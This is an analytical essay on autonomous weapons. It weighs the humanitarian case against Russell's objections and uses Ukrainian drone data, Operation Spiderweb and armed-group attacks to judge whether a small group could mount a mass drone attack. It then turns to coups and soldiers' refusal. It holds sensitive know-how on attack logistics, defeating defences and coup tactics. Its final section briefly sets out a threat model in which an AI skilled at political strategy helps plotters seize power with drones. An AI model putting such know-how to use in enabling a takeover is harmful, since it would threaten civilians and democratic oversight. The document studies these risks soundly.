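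He told 80,000 Hours that he expects only isolated use of autonomous weapons in the next five to ten years, and limited use of swarms in 15 to 20. He thinks the main obstacle is that armed forces are slow to adopt new technology. The American air force, for example, seats its drone operators in mock cockpits and dresses them in flight suits because pilots matter so much to its identity. He admits, though, that advances in AI he once expected by about 2040 are already happening, so his dates for weapons may also be too late.

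### The argument that machines could spare civilians

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a humanitarian case for autonomy. He argues that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, which a robot doesn't feel. A robot can also wait until it is sure of its target, because it has no life to protect. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* notes that some people go further and think developing such weapons might be morally imperative. They argue that if a machine would kill fewer innocent people, an army that sends soldiers instead has chosen the extra deaths.

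Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he finds the case very strong if the armed force is actually trying to spare civilians. He cites the history of bombing. American crews in the Second World War had to drop huge numbers of bombs to hit one factory, and they devastated cities as a result. Crews with guided bombs can now hit the factory alone, and many Americans came to expect drone strikes to kill no civilians.

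These examples show what precision can do, but people chose the targets of those guided bombs, so they aren't evidence that a machine would choose well. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misidentify targets in unfamiliar conditions, which are common in war. Scharre expects software to become better than people at recognising a rifle in someone's hands but, like Kallenborn, is much less confident that it could tell whether the person is an enemy.

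#### Russell's reply

Russell's main objection, made in 2016, would hold even if the machines were accurate. He says Arkin assumes that autonomous weapons would have exactly the same occasions to kill as soldiers do now, in the same places and against the same people. Russell compares this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. In 2022 he added that civilian deaths could rise greatly if people used the weapons more often, for different purposes or in less clear-cut situations.

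The reply is easy to put into numbers:

civilian deaths = deaths per attack × number of attacks

In the invented example used earlier, soldiers kill ten civilians in every hundred attacks and machines kill four. Machines therefore save lives if the number of attacks stays the same. But if they carry out 250 attacks where soldiers would have carried out 100, they also kill ten civilians, and the gain disappears. At 500 attacks, they kill twenty.

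Autonomous weapons may lead to more attacks. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers makes an offensive war politically easier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. But remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, so some of this effect comes from removing people from the battlefield rather than from letting machines choose targets. Scharre thinks AI could make war more likely by making leaders overconfident, or less likely by improving surveillance, which would make surprise attacks harder.

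Neither Scharre nor Russell believes that robots will make war bloodless. Russell says that if countries were willing to settle wars by having robots fight each other, they could settle them by playing tiddlywinks. Scharre recalls that the inventor of the Gatling gun hoped it would save lives by reducing the number of soldiers on the battlefield, but that its successors killed enormous numbers of people in the First World War.

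Russell also accuses some defenders of autonomous weapons of inconsistency. They say that the well-trained soldiers of civilised countries break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, yet they seem to assume that dictators and terrorists would use robots only within those laws. He doubts that everyone would leave a robot's "humanitarian setting" at 100 per cent.

Arkin can avoid this charge by limiting his claim to armed forces that want to obey the law. Such an army might kill fewer civilians with autonomous weapons, provided it did not also attack more often. Russell's reply does not refute this narrower claim, but it does mean that we can infer little from a good result in one army about what would happen once many others had the same weapons.

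### Which fears these arguments answer

If Scharre's criticisms of the film are right, an attack by a small group is less likely than the film suggests. The criticisms apply much less to leaders, who already have weapons and whose opponents in a city square rarely have air defences.

The military arguments are reasons for a country to have autonomous weapons, but they do not settle how many people should have to agree before anyone uses them. The need to defend a ship against missiles does not determine who may send armed drones into the capital. The argument from numbers comes closest to supporting concentrated command, because the advantage it describes is a force that needs few people. But an army could use fewer pilots and still require several officials to consent before it used the drones at home. Jamming makes that decision before launch more important, because nobody can recall a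 drone that has lost its link.

Arkin's argument may ease the fear about leaders, since a robot that always obeyed the law might restrain a leader better than frightened soldiers would. But that protection would last only as long as the command structure kept the leader from changing the software.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he accepts the basic reasoning behind the worry about leaders, but he is unsure how large the effect would be. He wants a more specific account of how one person or a small group would carry out a coup. He thinks such a coup would probably require armed forces far more automated than today's. He would worry more about a small group that gained control of powerful companies or of the information people receive.

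## Whether a small group could carry out a mass drone attack

Russell and Scharre disagreed mainly about what governments would build and what terrorists could organise, and in 2018 neither had much evidence. The war in Ukraine has since provided much more, and it suggests that an attack with tens of thousands of drones, the kind Russell fears, would still require a state or something like one. Attacks with a few drones don't, and some have already killed dozens of people.

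### How many people drone attacks take now

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have one operator each, according to *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary by Richard Drake for the British defence institute RUSI. Elsewhere, several people usually run one unmanned system, and an older, larger one can need 150 to 200, counting everyone who maintains it, flies it and finds its targets. Drake wants armed forces to let one person supervise many drones, so he has a reason to stress how many people are needed now, but his figure for Ukraine matches the one Scharre uses.

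A team can also fly one drone after another. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* reports that a short-range team often uses 10 to 15 munitions a day. At that rate, a thousand attacks would take 67 to 100 teams one day, or one team two or three months.

Michigan Public's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026) describes soldiers who launched at least ten long-range drones in about two hours, at targets hundreds of miles away. Their commander said setting up such launches used to take half a day.

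Ukrainian drone crews reported more than three million strike missions between March and 1 October 2026, or about 14,000 a day, according to national totals from Ukraine's defence ministry published in UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). If the crews' reports are accurate, all of Ukraine's drone units together fly about as many attacks in a day as Russell imagines a handful of people launching at once.

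Military drone units employ many people. Forces News (2026) cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia began the year with 80,000 soldiers in drone units and planned to have 165,000 by the end. Russia is still recruiting more drone troops even though guidance software has been spreading in both the Russian and Ukrainian armies.

Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, has tens of thousands of members. On one day in October 2026 it reported striking 2,370 targets, including 619 Russian soldiers, its second-highest daily total. Civilians would be much more vulnerable than soldiers at the front, who are spread out, under cover and expecting an attack. Even so, a large force with years of practice strikes hundreds of people on one of its best days.

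### How far software has replaced the pilot

Terminal guidance was rare until recently. In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, equal to roughly 0.5% of the two million or so drones it produced that year, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Trench Art, which covers the war, dates large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones.

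It is unclear what share of strikes now use AI guidance. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but they could still be a small minority if they started from a low base. The ministry adds that a human still decides whether to strike.

Terminal guidance raises the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The report finds that one or two drones can therefore often do what used to take eight or nine. The same number of pilots can score roughly four to eight times as many hits, even though a person still chooses every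 target. Much of the saving in people that Russell expects from full autonomy may come first from this more limited software.

The gain would probably be smaller away from the front. CSIS attributes the gain to guided drones not needing a steady radio link or a very skilled pilot, both of which are scarce in Ukraine because of jamming and losses. Pilots still have to find the target and get the drone near it. Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching Humans in the Loop*, cite an estimate that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability.

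Software that coordinates several drones has also reduced the number of operators needed. Firstpost reports that one Ukrainian system cut the operators needed for a mission from nine to three. But Ukrainian units typically used it with three drones, so they still had about one operator per drone. They never used it with more than eight, though its makers had tested it with 25. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed more than 200 drones that it said a single soldier controlled. Nobody has independently verified that claim.

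#### Drones that choose their own targets

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, still described drones that struck only after operators had determined the target. Its assessment was titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has since claimed that fully autonomous drones had already been used by then. He says that around the middle of 2024, ten drones cut their links to their operators near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed this and probably won't. There is no public evidence to check the claim against.

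In the best-documented case, a Russian drone killed three civilians on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They said that the drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also read the onboard software and said it showed what kinds of target the drones had been trained to attack.

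The reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. All the technical findings come from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS nevertheless called these deaths the first documented case of civilians being killed by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

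Russian operators sent the drones to a particular petrol station, so the software only had to choose a target there, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, near people who were sheltering. Several others failed to explode.

Scharre expected isolated uses like this within five to ten years. The computer that made the choice cost only a few hundred dollars, which gives some support to Choussat's view that attacking civilians takes less autonomy than fighting an army. This case is much weaker evidence about scale, because autonomy replaced about six pilots and an army still made, supplied and launched the drones.

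In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is testing systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. The news outlet Meduza knew of no deaths from them.

### Ukraine's strike on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) used small drones that it had smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at air bases deep inside the country, including one base 2,700 miles from Ukraine. The attack, Operation Spiderweb, took a great deal of time and many more people than you would expect from the price of the drones, although people often cite it as proof of what a few people with cheap drones can do. The drones reportedly cost about $2,000 each, so the 117 that took off cost less than $250,000.

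#### What it achieved

CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says Ukrainian operatives took around 150 drones into Russia. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* says 117 drones attacked four bases. The plan had included a fifth base, but munitions blew up on the way there, according to Janes' *Activity analysis*.

Estimates of the damage differ widely:

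| Who counted | Aircraft | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 destroyed | Over $7 billion |
| US officials, speaking to Reuters | About 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed | Not given |
| Analysts using satellite images | About 12 destroyed | Not given |
| Russia | 11 lost | $26 million |

TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* (2026) gives the Russian figures. The gap is partly due to wording, because Ukrainian officials told the Wall Street Journal that the 41 aircraft were destroyed or damaged. Based on the satellite evidence, Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones it launched. The drones hit no bombers at one of the four bases.

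Russia reported no casualties at the two bases where it admitted damage, and the only known death was a lorry driver's. The SBU was targeting aircraft, so the operation is poor evidence of how many people a similar number of drones could kill.

#### What it took

The SBU prepared for more than eighteen months. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's investigation, describes a married couple in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk who assembled 150 drones and hired drivers to move them. The drivers did not know what they were carrying. SBU officers in Ukraine directed the couple and checked that none of the drivers had links to Russian intelligence.

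President Zelensky said that every drone had its own pilot. The pilots trained for months and learned their target only at the last minute. The head of the Security Service of Ukraine said that only a few people knew the detailed plan and that he was in constant contact with the president. If Zelensky is right about the pilots, the operation took at least 124 people (117 pilots, the couple and five drivers), not counting the planners, the officers who handled the agents, the trainers, and the workers who made the drones in Ukraine.

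Better software could have replaced the pilots, who made up most of the 124 people. The drones already had some software that helped when the signal dropped. But the pilots were the easiest people for the SBU to provide, because they were its own trained staff and worked from Ukraine, where Russian police could not arrest them. Autonomy would have saved a few months of training and one day's flying. The operation would still have needed the couple, the drivers and the eighteen months of preparation.

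The operation also came close to failing inside Russia, even though a state security service ran it and the drivers had been screened. One of the five drivers discovered the drones and rang his employer, who talked him out of his suspicions. Another died when his load caught fire and exploded.

This matters for anyone who wants to launch far more drones. Two people assembled about 150, and five people moved them. At the same ratios, ten thousand drones would take about 130 people to assemble and 330 to move. Suppose (the figure is invented) that each driver has a one in a hundred chance of finding out and going to the police. The chance that somebody does is then:

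1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of drivers

The risk of exposure comes to about 5 per cent with five drivers and about 96 per cent with 330. A plotter with better arrangements might need fewer people, and the drivers' risks would not be fully independent. But the risk of exposure would still grow with the size of the attack, and self-targeting drones would not reduce it.

Operation Spiderweb shows that about a hundred drones can take a major military power by surprise. It is weaker evidence that a small group could do the same, because the operation had the support of a president, a security service and a wartime drone industry.

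### What armed groups have done

Armed groups have used drones for about a decade, mostly in small numbers. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State dropped grenades and small bombs from hobby drones. General Raymond Thomas, who then commanded American special operations forces, said about 70 drones flew in one 24-hour period, with up to twelve overhead at once.

In January 2018 unidentified attackers sent 13 drones against Russian forces in Syria, ten towards the Khmeimim air base and three towards a naval facility. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down seven and took control of the other six. It also hinted that a technologically advanced state had helped the attackers, but did not prove it.

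The table sets that attack beside some later ones and, for comparison, one of Russia's largest attacks on Ukraine.

| Attack | Drones | State help | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bases in Syria, January 2018 | 13 | Alleged by Russia | None |
| Military academy in Homs, Syria, October 2023 | Several | Alleged by Syria | At least 80 |
| US outpost in Jordan, January 2024 | 1 | Iran backs the militia | 3 |
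| Military sites in Myanmar's capital, April 2024 | 29, by the rebels' account | None known | None |
| Mosque in El Fasher, Sudan, September 2025 | Not established | Alleged, and denied by the United Arab Emirates | More than 70 |
| Ukrainian cities, 13–14 May 2026 | 1,567, with 56 missiles | Russia's own attack | 27 |

The number of deaths depends little on the number of drones. Russia launched 1,567 drones at Ukraine, by Zelensky's count, and killed 27 people, while several drones killed at least 80 people at a graduation ceremony in Homs. Ukraine has air defences, sirens and shelters, and the crowd at Homs had little warning. Russia was attacking buildings and infrastructure as well as people.

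This is evidence against part of the scalability argument, in which the number of weapons is the measure of an attack. If each of ten thousand drones killed one person, ten thousand people would die. The single drone in Jordan killed three people, but the Russian attack, by far the largest in the table, killed about one person for every 58 drones. Much smaller attacks are also a reason to worry, because a few drones have killed as many people as a large terrorist bombing, and there is no sign that autonomy contributed to those deaths.

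Nobody has claimed the Homs attack, so the size of the group behind it is unknown. The other attackers in the table were not small groups in Russell's sense. Observers blamed the strike in El Fasher on the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary organisation with tens of thousands of fighters. Myanmar's rebels have a parallel government. The Houthis in Yemen, who have flown drones as far as Tel Aviv, rule millions of people and receive weapons from Iran.

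Criminal groups often use drones, but they have killed few people in each attack. Mexico's army counted five cartel attacks with bomb-dropping drones in 2020 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. The 2023 attacks wounded about 40 people. In Rio de Janeiro, the Comando Vermelho gang used drones to drop explosives on police during a raid in October 2025. Jihadist insurgents in Mali and Burkina Faso have also begun arming small drones, generally to support ground attacks.

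Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 people killed by small drones in Haiti between March 2025 and January 2026, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children. The drones belonged to the government's side, which reportedly had help from a private military company founded by Erik Prince. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs were using drones widely. The killings took place over ten months and with a government's consent, so they differ from a single mass attack by a small group acting alone.

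This record covers what groups have tried, and it may be a poor guide to what they could do. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly three thousand people, far more than any earlier terrorist attack. But groups have had cheap drones and willing pilots for years without launching hundreds of drones at once, which suggests that a shortage of pilots is not the only thing holding them back.

### How well defences work

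The fullest public figures on interception come from Ukraine. *Россия сконцентрировала террор на столице Украины и ускоренно модернизирует баллистику* (2026), an analysis on the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, collects monthly totals for long-range Russian drones, including decoys.

| Month in 2026 | Launched | Intercepted | Not intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 8,150 | 7,642 | 508 | 93.8% |
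| June | 5,749 | 5,289 | 460 | 92.0% |
| July | 4,515 | 4,073 | 442 | 90.2% |
| August | 5,004 | 4,307 | 697 | 86.1% |
| September | 6,438 | 5,575 | 863 | 86.6% |

The number of drones that got through rose by 70 per cent between May and September, although Russia launched fewer, because the share stopped fell from 94 to 87 per cent. Some of those 863 will have been decoys or will have crashed without hitting anything.

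The defenders did best in the month when Russia launched the most drones, so the monthly figures don't support the assumption, common among Scharre's critics, that numbers alone would overwhelm any defence. Ukrainian sources mostly blame the defenders' later decline on faster, jet-powered drones. UNN's *Russia sharply increased attacks using jet-powered drones in September* (2026) reports that Russia had used more of them by 29 September than in all of August, and that the air force was waiting for manufacturers to supply defences it could field in quantity. Numbers may still have overwhelmed the defenders on some nights, which a monthly average would not show.

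These are claims by a government at war, and nobody outside it has published a comparable count. They are also not fully consistent. Zelensky said on 26 September that Russia had used more than 2,730 jet-powered drones that month and that Ukraine had stopped more than 1,500, or about 55 per cent. That leaves more than 1,200 unaccounted for, but OBOZ.UA points out that the air force's reports listed fewer than 700 hits by then. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Forces down some 4,700 aerial targets, over 48,000 drones in Sept* (2026) reports an air force claim that 1,935 jet-powered drones were destroyed over the whole month.

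The air force also claims to have neutralised more than 48,000 short-range drones in September, but an interception rate cannot be calculated without the number launched. Russia publishes no reliable interception rate, though Michigan Public reports that it intercepts most Ukrainian long-range drones.

#### What an interception costs

A Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Estimates for the Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia now mass-produces, mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000, so a defender who fired one Patriot at each drone would spend 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine mostly saves such expensive interceptors for incoming missiles. Against drones it uses guns, jamming and interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If it takes three interceptor drones at $3,000 each to bring down one Shahed, the defender spends $9,000, which is less than the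 attacker spent.

The cost comparison is worse for the defender when the target is a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars, because even one interceptor costs more than the drone. But a city would willingly pay $3,000 to stop a $500 drone from reaching a crowd. Cost matters most in a long war, where each side can exhaust the other, and a terrorist group does not need to win that kind of war.

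Defence also takes a lot of labour. Ukrainian drone operators reported nearly 500,000 missions to intercept aerial targets between March and 1 October, or more than 2,000 a day. Software may reduce the labour defenders need, as it may for attackers. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* says that Ukrainian interceptors already bring down Shahed drones autonomously and describes autonomy as a way to respond faster to mass attacks.

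#### Jamming

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam radio links so heavily that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets. Jamming is much less effective against a drone that no longer needs its link. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* describes a Ukrainian guidance module that, after the link has failed, can keep guiding a drone to a target a person has already chosen.

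Jamming has been one of the cheaper ways to protect a large area, because one transmitter can affect many drones. Terminal guidance is the software that most helps pilots at the front, but as it spreads it will weaken this defence, which cities might have relied on, and defenders will have to shoot down or catch more drones individually.

#### Cities and bases

An air base has a fence, a commander who decides who may enter, and a limited number of things worth attacking. Its defenders can concentrate guns and sensors around those targets and put aircraft under cover. Base defenses can still fail badly, as Operation Spiderweb showed, but a government can afford to protect its most important bases.

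A city has thousands of places where people gather, and defenders cannot guard them all equally. Drones they shoot down may fall on the people below. They also cannot jam radio signals for long without disrupting services that residents use. If one place is well protected, attackers can choose another, and OBOZ.UA reported that Russia widened its targets in September to include data centres and power lines.

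Kyiv has had more than four years to build up its defences and teach people when to take shelter. Its interception rates are very weak evidence of how well a city at peace could stop an attack, because the first few minutes might pass before anyone there knew what was happening.

### Which limits are falling

The need for skilled pilots is falling fastest. Terminal guidance already multiplies the hits each pilot can achieve, and the Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that software can sometimes choose the target too. Prices are also falling. The Decoder reports that a guidance module costs $50 to $100, while Hindustan Times gives a starting price of $150 for one from the same firm. At the $2,000 reported for each drone in Operation Spiderweb, ten thousand would cost $20 million, which a large cartel could afford but most terrorist cells could not.

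Producing that many drones is harder than paying for them. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million. That averages about 9,000 per company, so a group that wanted ten thousand would need more than a year's output from an average Ukrainian firm. Matlack and Gill expect Ukraine to make seven million drones in 2026. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, attributes the industry's growth partly to government grants and defence ministry orders, and reports that the industry lost more than two billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion.

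Small groups could buy or steal drones, as Russell expects. The electronics are hard to control because they are ordinary commercial goods. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found that more than half of the AI-related parts recovered from Russian unmanned systems came from companies based in the United States. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drones is not sold in Russia but is available through resale. Controls that cannot stop Russia from getting thousands of such parts are unlikely to stop a group that wants a hundred. But a private group that ordered ten thousand complete drones would be conspicuous.

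A larger attack is harder to keep secret, for the reasons that nearly made Operation Spiderweb fail. Coordination also remains a limit. Ukraine's swarm software had directed at most eight drones in combat by the time of Firstpost's report, and the drones at Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six. A group could launch many drones that don't coordinate with each other, but someone would still have to get them all ready at once.

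A state could remove several of these limits for a group by supplying finished drones and trained people. But the state would have to trust the group not to provoke a war in its name, and would risk investigators tracing the weapons back to it. Iran has accepted these risks with the Houthis and with militias in Iraq, but it has not given them thousands of drones for a single attack.

On present evidence, the more likely danger over the next few years is an attack with tens of drones, or perhaps a few hundred, by a group of several dozen people. Such an attack could kill as many people as the worst bombings have. Full autonomy would make it somewhat easier but isn't necessary, so rules that apply only to autonomous weapons would not prevent it.

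Another report of a single drone choosing its own target would not change this assessment much. Stronger evidence would be an army's drone units shrinking while its attacks increased, because that would show that software was replacing the people on the ground as well as the pilots. Russia's recruitment plans are evidence against such a shift. Independent confirmation that one crew had sent hundreds of self-targeting drones into combat at once would be stronger still, as would the discovery of several thousand armed drones held by a group that no state had supplied, even if the police found them before anyone was hurt.

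## Whether soldiers' refusal restrains leaders

A head of state with an army already has the weapons and people that a small group would struggle to assemble. Replacing soldiers with drones would free such a leader from a restraint only if soldiers hold leaders back today. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Some leaders have fallen because soldiers would not act for them, but others have carried on after soldiers refused.

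### Algiers, Moscow and Cairo

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. They had a regiment of Foreign Legion paratroopers and hoped that the rest of the French army there, more than 400,000 strong, would join them. De Gaulle went on television and radio in uniform and forbade soldiers to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, many refused to obey officers who sided with the plot, and the coup collapsed within days. Their refusal protected an elected president from the generals. If the army had consisted of drones that could not refuse orders, the outcome would have depended on whether de Gaulle or the generals controlled them.

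The Soviet plotters of August 1991 started from a much stronger position, since they included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow, where crowds gathered around the Russian parliament to defend Boris Yeltsin. Commanders whose units might have stormed the building hesitated or declined, and on the third day the defence minister withdrew the troops. By then three protesters had died. Accounts differ over whether anyone gave a firm order to attack, so some of the restraint may have come from the plotters themselves.

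Egypt's President Mubarak sent the army into Cairo in January 2011 after his police failed to stop mass protests. The army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. He resigned eleven days later, and the generals took over. In 2013 they removed an elected president, Mohamed Morsi. That August the police, with the army's support, cleared his supporters from a Cairo square, killing at least 817 people by Human Rights Watch's count. The army's restraint in 2011 therefore seems to have depended on whom it was being asked to protect.

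### Beijing, and how many willing soldiers a leader needs

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused an order to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. His superiors removed him, and he later went to prison. His army entered the city under other officers and was among the units that fired on civilians on the night of 3 June. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to a few thousand.

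Xu's refusal failed because the leadership could replace him. How far refusal restrains a leader depends partly on a simple ratio:

share of soldiers who must be willing = soldiers needed ÷ soldiers available

Suppose a crackdown takes 10,000 soldiers from a hypothetical army of 200,000. The leader needs only 5 per cent of the army, provided that he can find those soldiers and the other 95 per cent stand aside. If drones cut the number of people needed to 500, he needs only 0.25 per cent. Drones would make his task easier, but it would not be very hard without them.

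People willing to take part in a massacre may also be common. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion in Poland told his roughly 500 men that those who did not feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów could step out. About a dozen did. More dropped out once the killing began. The historian Christopher Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it. The battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

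### Coups as guesses about other soldiers

About half of all coup attempts fail. To find out why, the political scientist Naunihal Singh collected data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants for his book *Seizing Power*. Anderson (2016) quotes his definitions in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*. An attempt must involve some part of the army, police or security forces acting openly to overthrow the government. It succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and a substantively different one takes control.

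Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Even an officer who doesn't much care who governs has a strong interest in not being on the losing side of a fight within the army. Other scholars had treated coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins.

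Singh's model is a standard one in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose a colonel prefers the government. He values siding with it at 2 if the rest of the army does the same, joining the plotters at 1 if the rest of the army joins them, and ending up on the opposite side from everyone else at 0. If q is the chance that the others join the coup, he does better by joining too when:

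q × 1 > (1 − q) × 2

In this model, a colonel who dislikes the plotters will join them once he is more than two-thirds sure that everyone else will. If he cared enough about the government to value its survival at 9, he would need to be 90 per cent sure. Conscience means a plotter has to do more persuading, but a good enough bluff can overcome it.

This is why plotters hurry to capture radio stations. Davidson told Filan about another tactic from the book, in which the plotters call the senior officers together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and watch as nobody objects. The theory also explains why coups are seldom bloody. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their men to a lost cause and were reluctant to start a firefight with fellow soldiers, according to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge.

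According to Australian Outlook, Singh also finds a strong correlation between plotters' rank and their success. Generals are better placed than sergeants to convince an army that it has already changed sides. But they also command more troops, so the correlation does not by itself show that expectations matter more than strength. The Moscow coup attempt is better evidence, because the plotters had the support of nearly all the senior commanders, though not the head of the air force, and still failed to make their victory look certain.

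Rabinowitz thinks Singh puts too much weight on information. Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and other media in 2016 and lost anyway. In Ghana in 1967 the plotters confused the high command, but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. She suspects that how convincing a message is may depend on whether people already regard the government as illegitimate. If she is right, soldiers' loyalties do more to stop plotters than Singh's model implies, and replacing soldiers with machines would remove a stronger restraint on them.

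### When armies abandon a ruler, and how rulers prepare for it

Mass protest tests an army differently from a coup, because the soldiers face civilians. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The non-violent campaigns succeeded in 53 per cent of cases and the violent ones in 26 per cent, and non-violent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of the causation probably runs the other way, since soldiers who expect a ruler to fall have good reason to leave him. Zoltan Barany compared armies' responses to uprisings in Iran, Burma, China, eastern Europe and the Arab countries, and puts most weight on conditions inside the army, such as how united it is and how its members regard the regime.

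These studies don't include the orders that rulers never give because they fear soldiers will refuse. When Davidson told 80,000 Hours that armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a ruler usually doesn't know whether soldiers will fire. The risk of refusal may therefore restrain leaders more than the record of actual refusals suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

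Rulers also try to make refusal unlikely. Some recruit from groups that have little in common with likely protesters. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, for example, had many foreign Sunnis in its security forces, which stayed loyal when mostly Shia protesters took to the streets in 2011. Other rulers set up guards or militias outside the regular army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such rival forces make a coup less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force can provoke a coup attempt by officers who feel threatened.

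Rulers also use purges and terror. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) concludes from an economic model of coups that selective terror protects a regime while indiscriminate terror topples it. Purges also damage the state the ruler wants to control.

A drone force under a president's personal command would resemble a palace guard whose members could not change sides. De Bruin's finding suggests that the president would be most at risk while he was still building it, because his generals would have a reason to act against him before it was ready. They might not recognize the threat in time if the drones entered service as ordinary army equipment and the president gained personal control of them later.

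### How small a force has been enough

Forethought claims that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, usually of several hundred soldiers each, when those troops could keep other forces from intervening. It gives three even smaller examples in a footnote, taken from De Bruin's work.

| Coup | Soldiers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gabon, 1964 | 150 | French troops soon restored the president |
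| Dahomey (now Benin), 1967 | 60 | The president lost power |
| Ghana, 1981 | 10 | Jerry Rawlings took power and ruled until 2001 |

The footnote dates the Gabon coup to 1963 and counts it as a success. But the coup took place in February 1964, and France reversed it within about two days, so it fails Singh's one-week test for success. It better illustrates how little a small force can do once someone decides to resist.

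The other two cases, Dahomey and Ghana, support the claim, but both countries had small armies and had already been through several coups. Soldiers there had seen governments fall quickly and had reason to think it would happen again. Anderson argues that countries where bloodless coups are normal need quite a different analysis from those where a coup is an utter break with legitimacy. Forethought's researchers acknowledge that mature democracies rarely have even an attempted coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be.

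The sample is also biased towards success. Capozza points out that plotters act only when their prospects seem to justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate of close to one-half reflects how much risk plotters will accept rather than how weak governments are. For every group of ten soldiers that took a capital, many others of that size may have judged their chances too poor to try.

He also finds that plotters with the least firepower succeed at the highest rate. In his model, a plotter's strength comes from arms, command and closeness to power, and additional men add nothing. An officer who can walk into the president's office may need very few men. Counting weapons, whether rifles or drones, is therefore a poor way to measure the danger.

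### Could 10,000 drones do the same?

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones" could seize the key targets and intimidate the key people, if the AI were also very good at political strategy, including building alliances and making the plotters look stronger than they were. He did not explain how he got the number, so it seems best to treat it as an illustration.

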